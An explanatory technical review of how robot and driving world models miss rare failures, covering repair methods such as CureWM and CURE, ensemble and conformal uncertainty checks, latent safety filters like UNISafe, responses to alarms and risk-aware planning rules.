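The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* describes how Waymo tests its driving software on generated rare events. The Waymo World Model produces artificial camera and laser-sensor data for these tests. Waymo's engineers can change what the car does, rearrange the road and the other traffic, or describe a scene in words. The company's examples include an elephant, a tornado and a flooded residential area.

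Waymo built the model on Genie 3, a general video model from Google DeepMind, and argues that simulators trained only on a company's own driving data can't go beyond what its cars have recorded. Video from elsewhere could supply events that a model trained only on Waymo's recordings would omit. But according to The Decoder, Waymo's announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

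How a simulation should be validated depends on what it is used to test. Simulated floodwater has to produce realistic sensor readings to test whether the software detects it, and the depth and loss of grip also have to be realistic to test whether the car should drive on. In the flood that led to one of Waymo's 2026 recalls, the car had detected the water, so a test with water that only looked realistic might have missed the problem.

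### Telling a plausible prediction from an invented one

Generative models are least reliable for rare events. *Diachronic Sample Integration* (Zhao, Wong and colleagues, 2026) explains that training data contain so few extreme cases that a model's predictions of them depend partly on chance fluctuations late in training. One checkpoint (a saved version of the model) may omit extreme outcomes, while another may produce unrealistically extreme ones. For a diffusion model of financial returns, spreading 1,000 samples across 20 checkpoints, rather than drawing them all from one, roughly halved the error in estimates of the worst 5% of outcomes. The size of that gain may not carry over to robots.

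A tester can still use the idea by repeating a search on several checkpoints. If only one checkpoint produces the collision, the collision may well be an artifact of that checkpoint. Agreement between checkpoints is weaker evidence of a real risk than it looks, because they were all trained on the same data. Zhao and colleagues note that pooling can't correct an error the checkpoints all share or restore an outcome they all lack.

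It also helps to run the search where the event should be impossible. Seo and colleagues' search produced a spill from an open bag of beans, but not from a closed bag of beans or an open bag of sticky sweets, even though they searched for spills in all three cases. If the search had also produced a spill from the closed bag, the spill from the open bag of beans would have been little evidence of a real risk.

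The moments before an event often show whether it is plausible. When Seo and colleagues searched for a shrinking gap to the car ahead, the version with the penalties showed that car standing still as the robot's car approached, while in the version without them it warped and slid backwards. The person or program judging the video should play no part in the search, because the search can raise the vision-language model's score without changing anything meaningful. For this reason, Seo and colleagues used separate judges in the driving tests.

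These checks cannot establish that a prediction is physically correct. The penalties only keep the noise similar to the noise used in training, and a model with wrong physics can predict an impossible crash from ordinary noise. Where it is safe, the tester should carry out the action, using stand-ins if necessary. One real spill proves that the predicted outcome is possible. If 20 attempts produce none, the predicted spill may be impossible or just rare, and the tester should keep it on the hazard list until there is better evidence.

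## Repairing a model that leaves out failures

Suppose a robot arm carries cups to a shelf, and its world model predicts that every cup will arrive, even when the gripper barely holds it. A developer can let the robot work until it has dropped some cups, then train the model on those recordings. A faster way is to take the commands from a successful recording, change them so the grip loosens halfway through, and run them to see whether the cup falls. If the data already contain a few drops, the developer can give them more weight in training. If the world model is a simulator or generated code, the developer can also write in the missing rule, such as that a cup slips when the grip is too weak.

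Giving existing drops more weight can't work if the data contain none.

### Why data without a failure can't reveal it

Aguilar Martín gives a short proof, which the cart with the missing wall illustrates. Let $M$ be the set of states and actions in which the omitted event occurs, here every push that would carry the cart into the wall. Suppose no recorded run contains such a push, and two models agree everywhere outside $M$, but only one has a wall at position 8. They make the same prediction for every recorded step, so any score that depends only on those predictions is the same for both. Neither prediction error nor an acceptance test, which accepts a model if its predictions match a sample of runs, can therefore show from these runs that the model with the wall is better.

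Aguilar Martín fitted a linear formula to 40 runs in which a cart never hit a wall. The formula reproduced the cart's motion to within about $10^{-14}$ but predicted that the cart would pass through the wall. More runs of the same kind help only if one of them reaches the wall. A better learning algorithm doesn't help, because information about the wall must come from outside the sample, such as from a written specification or a prior assumption that tracks have ends.

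A related gap is that robot recordings often show only one action in each scene. Let $f(x, a)$ be a model that predicts success from a scene $x$ and an action $a$. *World Models Dream of Success* points out that if the data contain only the action $\pi(x)$ for each scene, the model $h(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$ fits the data as well as $f$ does, even though it ignores the action.

If the data also include a second action from the same starting point with the opposite outcome, a model that ignores the action must give both actions the same probability of success. A probability of 50% minimizes its usual logarithmic loss, which is then $2 \ln 2 \approx 1.39$ per pair, whereas a model that uses the action can get close to zero. Trained networks may not ignore actions, since they may learn from similar scenes, but the difference in loss is a reason to record both a success and a failure from the same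 starting point.

### Turning successful runs into failures

CureWM, the repair method in *World Models Dream of Success*, creates such pairs.

1. Divide a successful demonstration into approach, grasp, carry and place, and choose a moment to intervene.
2. From that moment on, alter the commands in one of the six ways that Yang and colleagues used, such as a weaker grip or an early release. Make several versions of increasing strength, and leave the earlier commands unchanged.
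3. Run every version from the original starting scene, in a simulator or on the robot, and record whether the task succeeds.
4. Drop a type of alteration if its stronger versions fail less often than its weaker ones.
5. Add the remaining runs, both failures and successes, to the original training data and continue training the whole network as before. If the model also outputs a value for each action, train it to give failed runs a value of zero.

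The main test used Cosmos Policy on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tabletop tasks. The researchers altered 27 demonstrations to produce 242 failures and 580 successes for training. They tested the model on 484 failures and 1,196 successes made by altering other demonstrations. They counted a prediction for a failed run as optimistic if its value was above 0.5.

Optimism bias fell from about 80% before the repair to an average of 38% across four separately repaired models, which ranged from 30% to 43%. The table compares the least biased of the four with a model trained for the same number of extra steps on the official data alone.

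| | Official data only | CureWM |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism bias | 79.5% | 30.2% |
| Success-failure value gap | 0.003 | 0.282 |
| AUROC | 0.495 | 0.743 |
| False alarms | 31.0% | 38.0% |

The test failures were new to the model, but most took place in familiar scenes. Only 53 of the 484 came from demonstrations absent from the official data. Optimism bias on those failures fell from 28.3% to 11.3%, but all 53 came from just three demonstrations.

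The repair also worked much better for some failures than others. AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for weak grips but stayed at about 0.5 when the alteration shook the arm during contact. The researchers also tested the repair on types of alteration left out of the training data. The repaired models still became less optimistic about weak grips and early releases, but they became more optimistic about tilted wrists in one of two test groups, where the bias rose from 58% to 70%. A developer who cares about a particular failure should therefore include it in the repair's training data.

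### The repair on a physical arm

The researchers also repaired Ctrl-World, a video model, for a Franka arm that picks up a cup and puts it down. They trained it on 90 failures, 24 altered runs that had succeeded and 31 ordinary successes. A comparison model trained for the same number of steps on only the 31 ordinary successes. They counted a prediction as optimistic if its final image was closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure.

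Over two rounds of 15 new failures each, the comparison model's predictions were optimistic for 27 of 30 failures (90%) and the repaired model's for 10 of 30 (33%). A second repaired model's predictions were optimistic for 12. Three people also watched the first round's videos without knowing which model had made them. By majority vote, they saw a success in 8 of the 15 videos from the model before repair and in none from the repaired model. The image comparison had counted 13 and 6 of these videos as optimistic, so it probably overstates the bias in both models.

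Part of the gain could come from having 145 different runs to learn from instead of 31. The successful altered runs alone can't explain the gain, because adding those 24 runs to the comparison model's data left it optimistic about all 15 failures in the first round. Repairing the model on the cup task gave no benefit when the arm picked up cubes, although a separate repair with cube failures gave a small one.

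### Which failures to train on

A robot's own mistakes are another source of failures, but a good policy makes few. The researchers ran Cosmos Policy for 8,000 simulated episodes and got 238 failures, most of them on two of the ten tasks. They then trained one model on 140 of these failures and another on 140 constructed ones. Both models had the same number of failures per task, the same 580 successful altered runs and the same amount of training.

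The value gap was 0.014 with the policy's own failures and 0.124 with the constructed ones. The policy's own failures lowered the average value of successful runs almost as much as that of failed runs, so the model didn't get much better at telling them apart. The constructed failures probably worked better because each starts with the same commands as a success, which makes it easier to see which change caused the failure. However, the comparison favours the constructed failures because the test failures came from the same six alterations, so it doesn't show which kind is better for predicting the mistakes a policy makes in use.

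Simply repeating the 300 failed runs in the official data more often had almost no effect, leaving optimism bias at 78.3%.

Running the altered commands to check their outcomes reduced the model's bias on new failures. When the researchers instead labelled all altered runs as failures without checking, the bias on new failures was 57.9% rather than 30.2%, although the bias on training failures was lower, at 10.3% rather than 16.9%. The 580 false labels had trained the model to give low values to actions that work.

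### Making failures in a simulator

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, produced failures on a much larger scale. In a simulator, they shifted, rotated or mistimed successful grasps of 96 objects and recorded about 62,000 runs. The simulator gave them the exact position of each object, which they used to focus training on the object and the points of contact.

Of five existing video models tested on runs like these, the best predicted the objects' positions only 10.4% more accurately than a still copy of the first image, and two did worse. Training one model, Cosmos3 Nano, on a mixture of successes and failures with the extra training objectives reduced its error by 28.2%. The new data alone reduced it by 24.9%. The error in the predicted difference between two actions fell by 43.3%.

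Replacing successes with failures in the training data can make a model less accurate on successes. A model trained only on successful holds had an average error of 12.78 pixels when the gripper closed without securing the object. Replacing half of the holds with such failures reduced this error to 10.48 pixels but raised the error on successful holds from 7.09 to 7.33 pixels.

The same training can also make a model worse. DreamDojo's error in predicting objects rose from 9.57 to 11.62 pixels, compared with 9.38 for the still copy. Cosmos3 Nano's predicted images became slightly more similar to real videos of failures, but this doesn't show that it predicted the right outcome. Zhao and colleagues leave closed-loop control to future work, so it is unknown whether a robot would choose better actions with these models.

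### Side effects of the repair

In the LIBERO-Goal test, CureWM raised the false alarm rate from 31% to 38%. Most of the increase came from tilted wrists, where the rate rose from 35% to 68%. Many tilted grasps succeed, so a planner that rejected every action with a value of 0.5 or less would reject many that would work.

On LIBERO-10, a set of longer tasks, the repaired model had an optimism bias of only 2.5%, but it also predicted failure for 99.4% of successful runs. The repair did not cause these false alarms, since the rate had been 99.7% before it. The cutoff may be partly responsible. The training values shrink by 1% for each step that remains before success, so even a perfect prediction would be below 0.5 when more than about 70 steps remain. A different cutoff wouldn't have helped much, though, because the model's AUROC was 0.493, no better than guessing.

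The predicted videos also improved less than the values. On 231 of the LIBERO-Goal failures, optimism bias fell from 73% to 28% in the values but only from 56% to 45% in the videos. A planner that scores the predicted images would therefore benefit less than one that uses the values.

In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, some repaired models became worse at the tasks themselves. The first repair used failures from grasping tasks, and an expanded version added drawers and doors.

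| Training | AUROC | Opened the drawer | Closed the double door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0.634 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Grasping failures, 5,000 steps | 0.674 | 17 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Grasping failures, 20,000 steps | 0.677 | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Expanded, 5,000 steps | 0.839 | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Expanded, 20,000 steps | 0.780 | 25 of 30 | 28 of 30 |

Cosmos Policy uses one network to choose movements and predict their results, so training on failed runs can also teach it to make the failed movements. When the researchers trained it on the results of failed runs but not on the movements, it closed the door in all 30 episodes. It still opened the drawer in only 20, and its value gap was about half as large. Developers can avoid teaching the policy failed movements by keeping the world model separate from it.

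Although the predictions improved, the researchers also found no statistically clear gain in task success when they used the predicted values to pick the best of several candidate actions.

### Reweighting the data with CURE

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) introduces CURE (Certify, Upweight, Rollout, Explore) to improve predictions for actions that the robot rarely chose during data collection. CURE is unrelated to CureWM, despite the similar name.

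The correction gives each recording the weight

$$\alpha(x, a) = \frac{\nu(a \mid x)}{\pi_b(a \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_b$ is the probability that the robot chose action $a$ in scene $x$ when the data were collected, and $\nu$ gives every action the same probability. If the robot pushed a block left in 95% of recordings and right in 5%, the weights are $0.5/0.95 \approx 0.53$ and $0.5/0.05 = 10$. Each push to the right then counts 19 times as much as a push to the left. If the robot never pushed right, there is no recording to multiply, so no choice of weights can show the model what such a push does. Very large weights also make training unstable, so Kim and colleagues cap them. After this correction, they can continue training with weights that favour the actions the planner chooses.

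The results are given as regret, on a scale where the best available action scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average. In a simulated block-pushing task where 5% of recordings contained unusual actions, reweighting lowered regret from 0.25 to 0.17, and favouring the planner's actions lowered it to 0.14. With only 0.5% unusual actions, all three models had a regret of 0.72 or 0.73.

New recordings helped in cases that reweighting couldn't fix. Adding 300 recordings of actions missing from the data reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29. Adding 300 recordings from the usual data source reduced it to 0.38, as did recording the actions the model was most uncertain about.

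To decide whether new data are necessary, CURE compares the planner with each fixed action $b$:

$$\text{Cert}_b = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat u_\pi(x) - \hat u(x, b)\big] - \hat\varepsilon\,\lVert \hat\alpha_b - \hat\alpha_\pi \rVert$$

The first term is the planner's predicted advantage over always taking $b$. The second is a safety margin, equal to the model's estimated error, $\hat\varepsilon$, times a measure of how poorly the data cover the actions that distinguish the planner from $b$. If the result is too low for some $b$ and the data rarely contain that action, CURE requests new recordings of it. CURE also applies the test to single decisions. In the block-pushing task, decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest.

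The full method lowered average regret across four sets of tasks from 0.69 to 0.39 when unusual actions were rarest, from 0.26 to 0.18 when they made up 5% of the data, and from 0.13 to 0.11 when they made up 25%. Reweighting alone is riskier. At 25%, it raised average regret from 0.13 to 0.17 because the weights added noise where the data were already good enough.

CURE corrects for rare actions, but not for rare outcomes of common ones. If a delivery robot has taken a route past stairs thousands of times, CURE gives that route a low weight because it is common, even if the model underestimates the chance of a fall. If the recordings used to estimate $\hat\varepsilon$ contain no falls, the estimate won't account for them either, and the planner can pass the test while choosing the dangerous route.

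### Writing the missing rule

An engineer who knows the missing rule can add it to a simulator or generated code without training data. Aguilar Martín tested whether a language model could find the rule itself. The language model received the cart's equations of motion without the wall, plus data from 40 random runs, and wrote a simulator. If the simulator did not reproduce every run, the language model received the mismatches and revised the code. Aguilar Martín repeated the test with a pendulum whose swing ends at a hard stop.

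10 of the 20 sets of runs contained no collision when the wall was at position 8. GPT-5.4 and a smaller version each wrote a program without the wall for each of these sets. All of these programs passed the acceptance test, and the planner then drove the cart into the wall in every episode.

When the runs did include contact with the wall or the stop, the two models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. Many attempts used the same runs, so this is weaker evidence than 111 independent tests. Two of the six incorrect programs covered only collisions like those in the data, for example by stopping the cart only at low speed close to the wall, and the acceptance test rejected them. The other four had the pendulum's real stop and an invented one on the opposite side. Three of these also passed a test on 40 new runs, because no run reached the invented stop. Aguilar Martín found the error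 by comparing the programs with the true dynamics on a grid of states and actions.

In the simulation with sticky patches, language models failed in all 156 attempts to recover the rule for a two-dimensional region, even with more guidance and three times as many revisions. Most often they replaced a round patch with a straight boundary. This matters for robots because many hazards, such as a wet patch on a floor, are two-dimensional regions.

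The models could write the code, since they produced an exact program whenever the description included the full rule. GPT-5.4 worked out the radius in all 20 attempts when given the patch's round shape and centre, but failed in all 20 when given only the shape. A standard least-squares circle fit found the centre and radius to within a tenth of the radius in 12 of the same 20 datasets. With contacts spread more widely around the patch, the circle fit succeeded in all 20 and GPT-5.4 still in none. A developer who knows the shape of a hazard should therefore estimate its position and size numerically and use the language model only to write the code. Aguilar Martín ran these tests in July 2026, and newer models may do better.

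### The order of work

1. **Repair the model.** Write the missing rule if it is known. Otherwise, record failures of every type that matters, along with successful runs from the same scenes, and check each outcome by running the commands.
2. **Retest on new failures.** These should come from scenes that played no part in the repair and, where possible, have different causes. Of 650 programs in Aguilar Martín's experiments that perfectly reproduced the runs used to write them, 40 failed on new runs.
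3. **Check false alarms.** The test needs altered commands that succeed as well as ordinary successes, with a separate rate for each type of alteration. An average can hide a large increase in one type, as it did for tilted wrists.
4. **Check task success.** The robot should carry out its tasks with the repaired model, and the developer should compare the result with a model that had the same amount of extra training but no new failures. On four sets of LIBERO tasks, average success was 98.7% before the repair, 96.8% after extra training on the official data and 96.6% with CureWM, so nearly all of the loss came from the extra training itself.

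If the model fails a check, the developer has to change the repair and run all three checks again. The second retest needs a new set of failures, because the developer used the first set to decide what to change.

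## Detecting unreliable predictions while the robot is running

Even a repaired model will make bad predictions in situations that its developers never tested. A robot can watch for these while it works. Before it pushes a mug, it can check whether the training data included similar pushes. After the push, it can check whether the mug ended up where the model predicted. The first check can prevent an accident, but it catches only unfamiliar situations. The second can also reveal a mistake in a familiar situation, but the mug may already have fallen.

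### How an ensemble measures uncertainty

A common check before an action compares the predictions of several models, known as an ensemble. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, trained five small networks alongside a world model. Each network $f_k$ predicts what follows from a state $s$ and an action $a$. Their disagreement is the variance of the $K$ predictions around the average prediction $\bar f$:

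$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert f_k(s,a) - \bar f(s,a) \rVert^2$$

Suppose five networks predict how far a mug will slide. For a familiar push, they predict 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 cm, so their disagreement, measured as sample variance, is 0.025 cm². For an unfamiliar push, they predict 4, 6, 9, 11 and 15 cm, and the disagreement is 18.5 cm².

The networks start from different random weights. Training makes their predictions agree where there is plenty of data, because they all have to fit the same examples, but nothing corrects their differences where data is missing. Disagreement is therefore a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty affects it less. If the same push moves the mug 5 cm half the time and 15 cm the other half, networks with enough data all predict the average, 10 cm.

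With limited data, random outcomes also leave the networks with different averages, and the variance doesn't separate this from a lack of knowledge. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, present a system called UNISafe that tries to separate the two. Each of its networks predicts a bell curve, with a spread as well as an average. The disagreement score is the entropy $H$, a measure of spread, of all the curves combined, minus the average entropy of the individual curves:

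$$u = H\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} f_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(f_k)$$

If every network predicts the same curve, the score is zero, however wide the curve is. Suppose two networks' averages are 4 cm apart. The score is 0.67 if both curves have a standard deviation of 1 cm, but 0.12 if both have a standard deviation of 4 cm, because the wider curves largely overlap. The variance of the two averages is 8 cm² in both cases.

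The check has to consider the action as well as the predicted state. In one of Seo and colleagues' simulations, the model's training data contained no examples of a car entering a certain region. When the model had to predict this, it instead predicted that the car would jump to a safe place, which looked like an ordinary state. In a related test, a filter that examined only predicted states classified 44% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe.

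### When every member is wrong in the same way

Ensemble members usually learn from the same data, so they share its gaps. Suppose a developer fits five linear formulas, where Aguilar Martín fitted one, to different sets of cart runs that never reach the wall. All five would predict, with almost no disagreement, that the cart passes through the wall. If few runs came close to the wall, neural networks might disagree there, but only because they had little data for that position, and none of them would predict a wall.

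Ensemble members can share other errors too. UNISafe's networks all receive their input from the same image encoder, so none of them receives details that the encoder discards, such as whether a mug is full. Seo and colleagues also warn that the networks may not capture the world model's own uncertainty, because they are separate from it and are trained to imitate it.

### Setting the alarm threshold

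Conformal prediction sets an alarm threshold from a sample of ordinary runs. Suppose a developer sets aside 19 runs not used in training and records the highest disagreement in each. Seventeen of these scores are below 0.30, and the other two are 0.34 and 0.41. To limit false alarms to 10% of ordinary runs, the developer ranks the scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score with rank $\lceil 0.9 \times (19+1) \rceil = 18$, which is 0.34. A new run from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so the chance that its score exceeds the threshold is at most 2 in 20.

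For $N$ runs and a false alarm rate of $\alpha$, the rank is $\lceil (1-\alpha)(N+1) \rceil$. A 1% false alarm rate needs at least 99 runs, because with fewer, the rank exceeds $N$.

Seo and colleagues used 30 runs to calibrate the alarm threshold for a robot arm playing Jenga. Thresholds based on each run's highest score were too high and missed unfamiliar situations, so they instead used the score that 90% of each run's steps stayed below. This guarantees that a new ordinary run has at least a 90% chance of keeping at least 90% of its steps below the threshold. A run of 300 steps could meet this standard and still set off 30 alarms. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With only 30 runs, there is about a 4% chance of getting a threshold that more than 20% of ordinary runs would fail.

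The guarantee assumes that new runs come from the same conditions as the calibration runs. This assumption fails if the robot moves to a different kitchen. It can also fail if the calibration runs are human demonstrations but a planner chooses the actions in the new runs, since planners tend to pick actions whose predicted outcomes are too favorable.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee limits only false alarms. It does not ensure that the alarm catches bad predictions, and even a score made of random numbers would satisfy it.

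A single threshold may also be wrong for predictions at different distances, because disagreement normally grows as a model predicts further ahead. Liu and colleagues compare the disagreement at each predicted step with the average for that distance, and flag the step if its disagreement is more than two standard deviations higher. During training, they discard any predicted rollout with at least a quarter of its steps flagged, so that a driving policy doesn't learn from it. They also reward the policy for visiting states where the networks disagree, to collect useful data, whereas a safety measure would discourage such visits.

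Removing unreliable predictions from training can make a policy more successful without making it safer. In the driving simulator CARLA, the average distance driven rose from 391 metres with the standard method, DreamerV3, to 502 metres with a method that does this. But crash intensity, for which lower is better, also rose, from 2,449 to 3,064. If this measure adds up over a trip, the intensity per metre was about the same.

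### Safety filters that look ahead for failures

A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could lead to an unsafe state. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built filters that use a latent dynamics model and are meant to prevent failures that are hard to describe with equations, such as spilling sweets from an open bag.

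1. Train the world model on recorded runs. For the bag, these were 1,000 runs of random movements, 150 safe lifts and 150 spills.
2. Label the images that show a failure, and train a classifier $\ell(z)$ that gives safe latent states $z$ a positive score and failures a negative one.
3. Calculate a safety value $V(z)$, the worst score the robot will meet from state $z$ onwards if it does everything it can to avoid failure.
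4. Train a fallback policy to choose the action that leads to the highest safety value.
5. While the robot runs, predict the state after each proposed action. If its safety value is above a small threshold, execute the action. Otherwise use the fallback.

The calculation in the third step is called reachability analysis. For a model that predicts a single next state $z'$ for each action, the safety value satisfies

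$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\right\}$$

Suppose the bag is still full, so the classifier gives it a score of 1, but the robot has jerked it upwards so fast that every action now leads to a spill, with a value of −1. The safety value is then $\min(1, -1) = -1$, even though nothing has fallen out yet. There are too many latent states to calculate this exactly, so a learning algorithm approximates the values using simulated experience from the world model.

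In one simulation, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one recorded failure, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure only at step 28. A block fell in 36% of runs without the filter and 20% with it.

On a real Franka arm, a policy that had learned to lift the bag from the wrong end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter it spilled them in 4, and in 3 of those only one sweet fell out. A policy that had learned to lift the bag properly lost a single sweet in 15 runs, with or without the filter.

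The filter can be no better than the model's predictions. Nakamura and colleagues trained a model of a simulated car on data without right turns, and the filter wrongly treated states as unsafe when the car could escape only by turning right. This error made the filter too cautious. The model that showed a car jumping to safety causes the opposite error, in which the filter allows dangerous actions.

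### Treating unreliable predictions as failures

UNISafe changes the score in the second step to

$$\min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\varepsilon - u)\}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the conformal threshold and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The score is now negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if disagreement exceeds the threshold. The rest of the calculation stays the same, so the robot also avoids states from which it could not escape unreliable predictions.

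The table shows the share of runs that ended in failure. In the simulated tests, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The harder version varied the blocks' size, weight and friction.

| Test | No filter | Filter without uncertainty | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, policy trained by trial and error | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Blocks, policy trained on demonstrations | 44% | 51% | 15% |
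| Harder blocks, trial and error | 52% | 49% | 22% |
| Harder blocks, demonstrations | 58% | 62% | 31% |
| Real Jenga, replayed failures | All, by selection | 82% | 8% |

For the policies trained on demonstrations, the filter that did not use uncertainty estimates was worse than no filter. One likely reason is that it replaced some actions with fallbacks that looked safe only because the model underestimated their risk.

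In the first test, UNISafe overrode 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the filter without uncertainty, and left 8% of tasks unfinished instead of 1%. The share of tasks completed safely still rose from 68% to 72%. A version that used ordinary variance failed slightly less often than UNISafe, in 18% of runs, but left 28% of tasks unfinished.

For the Jenga test, Seo and colleagues trained the model on 720 runs, including 90 failures, and then replayed 50 command sequences that had toppled the tower. This is good evidence that the filter can interrupt bad commands, but it doesn't show how often the filter would interrupt good ones. The arrangement of the blocks also varied only slightly.

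The uncertainty term helps most when data are scarce. In the car simulation, with 1,000 expert runs and 50 random ones, adding the term raised the filter's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe states) from 84% to 93%. With 500 random runs, the filter reached 97% with or without the term.

### Comparing the prediction with what happened

Comparing the model's prediction with sensor readings after an action can catch errors that all the ensemble members share. When the cart hits the wall that is missing from the model, the model predicts that the cart will keep moving, but the sensors show that it has stopped. This mismatch could trigger an alarm at first contact, which would be early enough to save the cart's reward but too late to protect a person standing in the wall's place.

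The size of the difference between the predicted and actual camera images is a poor measure of danger. A moving shadow can change many pixels without affecting the task, while a slipping grip may change only a few. *When to Trust Imagination* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network, FFDC, trained to estimate whether a mismatch matters. It compares the latest camera image with the predicted ones, using the remaining actions and the written instruction as context, and outputs a confidence score. The robot replans if the score falls below 0.5. The training data included demonstrations, failed runs and deliberately corrupted actions.

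On 50 simulated tasks with randomised scenes, a robot that carried out 64 actions at a time without a check succeeded in 87.4% of runs. FFDC raised this to 88.2%. The success rate was 85.1% when the robot replanned whenever the images differed too much, and 85.4% when it compared latent states instead. On six tasks with a real two-armed robot, FFDC succeeded 13.33 percentage points more often than the robot with no check.

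A stalled robot can pass a consistency check, as happened in some of the failed runs that Ruan and colleagues examined. They also averaged consistency over whole episodes, so their score can identify a failed run only after it ends. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents a monitor called Sentinel, which has two separate checks. One detects erratic behaviour by measuring how much the planned actions change from moment to moment. The other addresses stalling by using a vision-language model to assess whether the robot is making progress on the task.

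Ruan and colleagues also tried to estimate consistency before the robot acts. Their program generates eight predictions and chooses the action whose prediction is closest to the average of all eight. This raised the success rate from 66.6% to 67.3% in a simulated kitchen, about eight more successes in 1,200 trials, and from 90.2% to 93.0% on a set of two-armed tasks. All eight predictions come from the same model, so anything the model has not learned is missing from all of them.

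A robot can check specific outcomes instead of comparing images. In *EMPIRIC*, the planning program lists what should be true after each movement, for instance that two glued blocks are still attached after the robot lifts one. If a listed outcome is more likely false than true, the robot stops the sequence. The program can then change the plan, gather more information or correct the simulator. The check covers only the listed outcomes, so a robot that monitors the blocks could still miss a glass it has knocked over.

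### What the robot should do after an alarm

Detecting a failure is much easier than preventing it. In *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models*, Qin, Tan and Wang (2026) trained a detector to compare camera images with the world model's earlier predictions. It separated failed from successful episodes with an AUROC of 0.992 and detected 97.1% of failures. But when the robot replanned after each alarm, success rose only from 97.85% to 97.92%, which means failures fell from 86 to about 83 in 4,000 episodes. The model had learned from successful demonstrations, so its predictions were unreliable once something had gone wrong.

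Qin and colleagues did a little better by giving the robot a specific goal. A vision-language model compares the current image with the predicted one and writes a short instruction, such as telling the robot to pick up a bottle that should be in the gripper. This raised the success rate to 98.10%, with about ten fewer failures than without the detector.

When failures are rare, most alarms are false even with a good detector. Qin and colleagues set the threshold so that the alarm would go off in about 5% of successful episodes. At a success rate of 97.85%, about 70% of alarms would then be false. The robot's response to an alarm therefore has to be safe even when nothing is wrong.

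| Response | When it helps | When it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The robot needs more time or a shorter stopping distance | It stays in a dangerous place for longer |
| Stop | The robot is stable and nothing is moving towards it | It is balancing, pressing on someone or blocking traffic |
| Gather information | A new camera angle or a light touch could settle the question | The test is itself risky |
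| Use a fallback | Tests have shown that the fallback works from this state | The fallback depends on the same wrong prediction |
| Hand over to a person | The person is paying attention and has time to act | Harm is only seconds away |

Stopping is not always safe. An arm that freezes while pressing someone's hand against a table keeps pressing, and a humanoid that freezes while leaning may fall over. Moving can also be the wrong default. A Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. The designer has to decide in advance what the robot should do in each of these situations, because the model's predictions may be unreliable once the alarm has gone off.

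When UNISafe rejects a proposed action, it uses the fallback if disagreement about the fallback is below the threshold. Otherwise the robot halts and asks for help. In the Jenga experiments, the arm kept working when the target block was a different colour, and halted when the camera image was very different from the training data. Halting suits this task because an untouched tower usually stays up.

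The right response also depends on what caused the alarm. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that a mismatch may mean the movement failed, the robot confused two objects, or it updated its record of the scene wrongly. The paper recommends rechecking what later decisions depend on, without scanning the whole scene after every action. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* describes an inspection system that uses conformal thresholds to separate successes, known failures and out-of-distribution cases. A robot could use a prepared recovery for a known failure and call a person for an unfamiliar one.

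### How delay limits the benefit

An alarm prevents harm only if the robot has time to respond. A mug that slips from a gripper 75 cm above the floor lands after about 0.39 seconds. An FFDC check takes 0.015 seconds, but an alternative method that Wang and colleagues tested needs a new prediction from the full model, which takes 1.9 seconds, so the mug would land well before the check finished. Even the faster check is unlikely to save the mug, because the arm would also have to catch it, but it could stop the robot from stepping on the pieces.

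Detection rates can hide late alarms. Qin and colleagues scored each episode by its highest alarm signal, so an alarm just before the end counted as much as an early one. Wang and colleagues note in *Towards Safe World Models* that a tester needs a record of when each failure began to measure the delay. The tester can then compare the time between alarm and harm with the time the robot needs to respond.

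Forecasting failures can give the robot more time to respond. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector that recognises failures in the current image with a predictor that estimates the risk of a proposed action before the robot carries it out. But this earlier warning relies on another learned prediction, which may also be wrong.

A robot that slows down at the first sign of trouble can also tolerate a longer delay in the alarm. The delivery robot that needs 2.5 metres to stop from 2 metres per second would need 3.5 metres if the alarm came half a second late. At 1 metre per second, it would need about 1.1 metres with the same delay.

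## Choosing actions when the model may be wrong

An alarm often leaves a robot little time to respond, so its planner should also allow for model errors when it compares actions. In the stair-edge example, the short route earns 10 points, the safe route earns 6, and a fall loses 1,000. The short route carries a 2% chance of a fall, but a planner that maximises expected return will take it if its model puts that chance at 0.2% or omits the fall. A more cautious rule can correct the choice when the estimate is 0.2%, but when the model omits the fall, the planner needs information from outside the model.

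The table gives the main rules. Here $G(a)$ is the return from an action sequence $a$, and $\hat p$ stands for the model's probabilities.

| Rule | What the planner looks for | What the designer has to set |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | $\max_a \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[G(a)]$ | Rewards and costs |
| Conditional value at risk | $\max_a \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[G(a)]$ | The worst share of outcomes, $\alpha$ |
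| Limit on the probability of harm | $\max_a \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[G(a)]$ with $\hat p(\text{harm}) \le \delta$ | The limit, $\delta$ |
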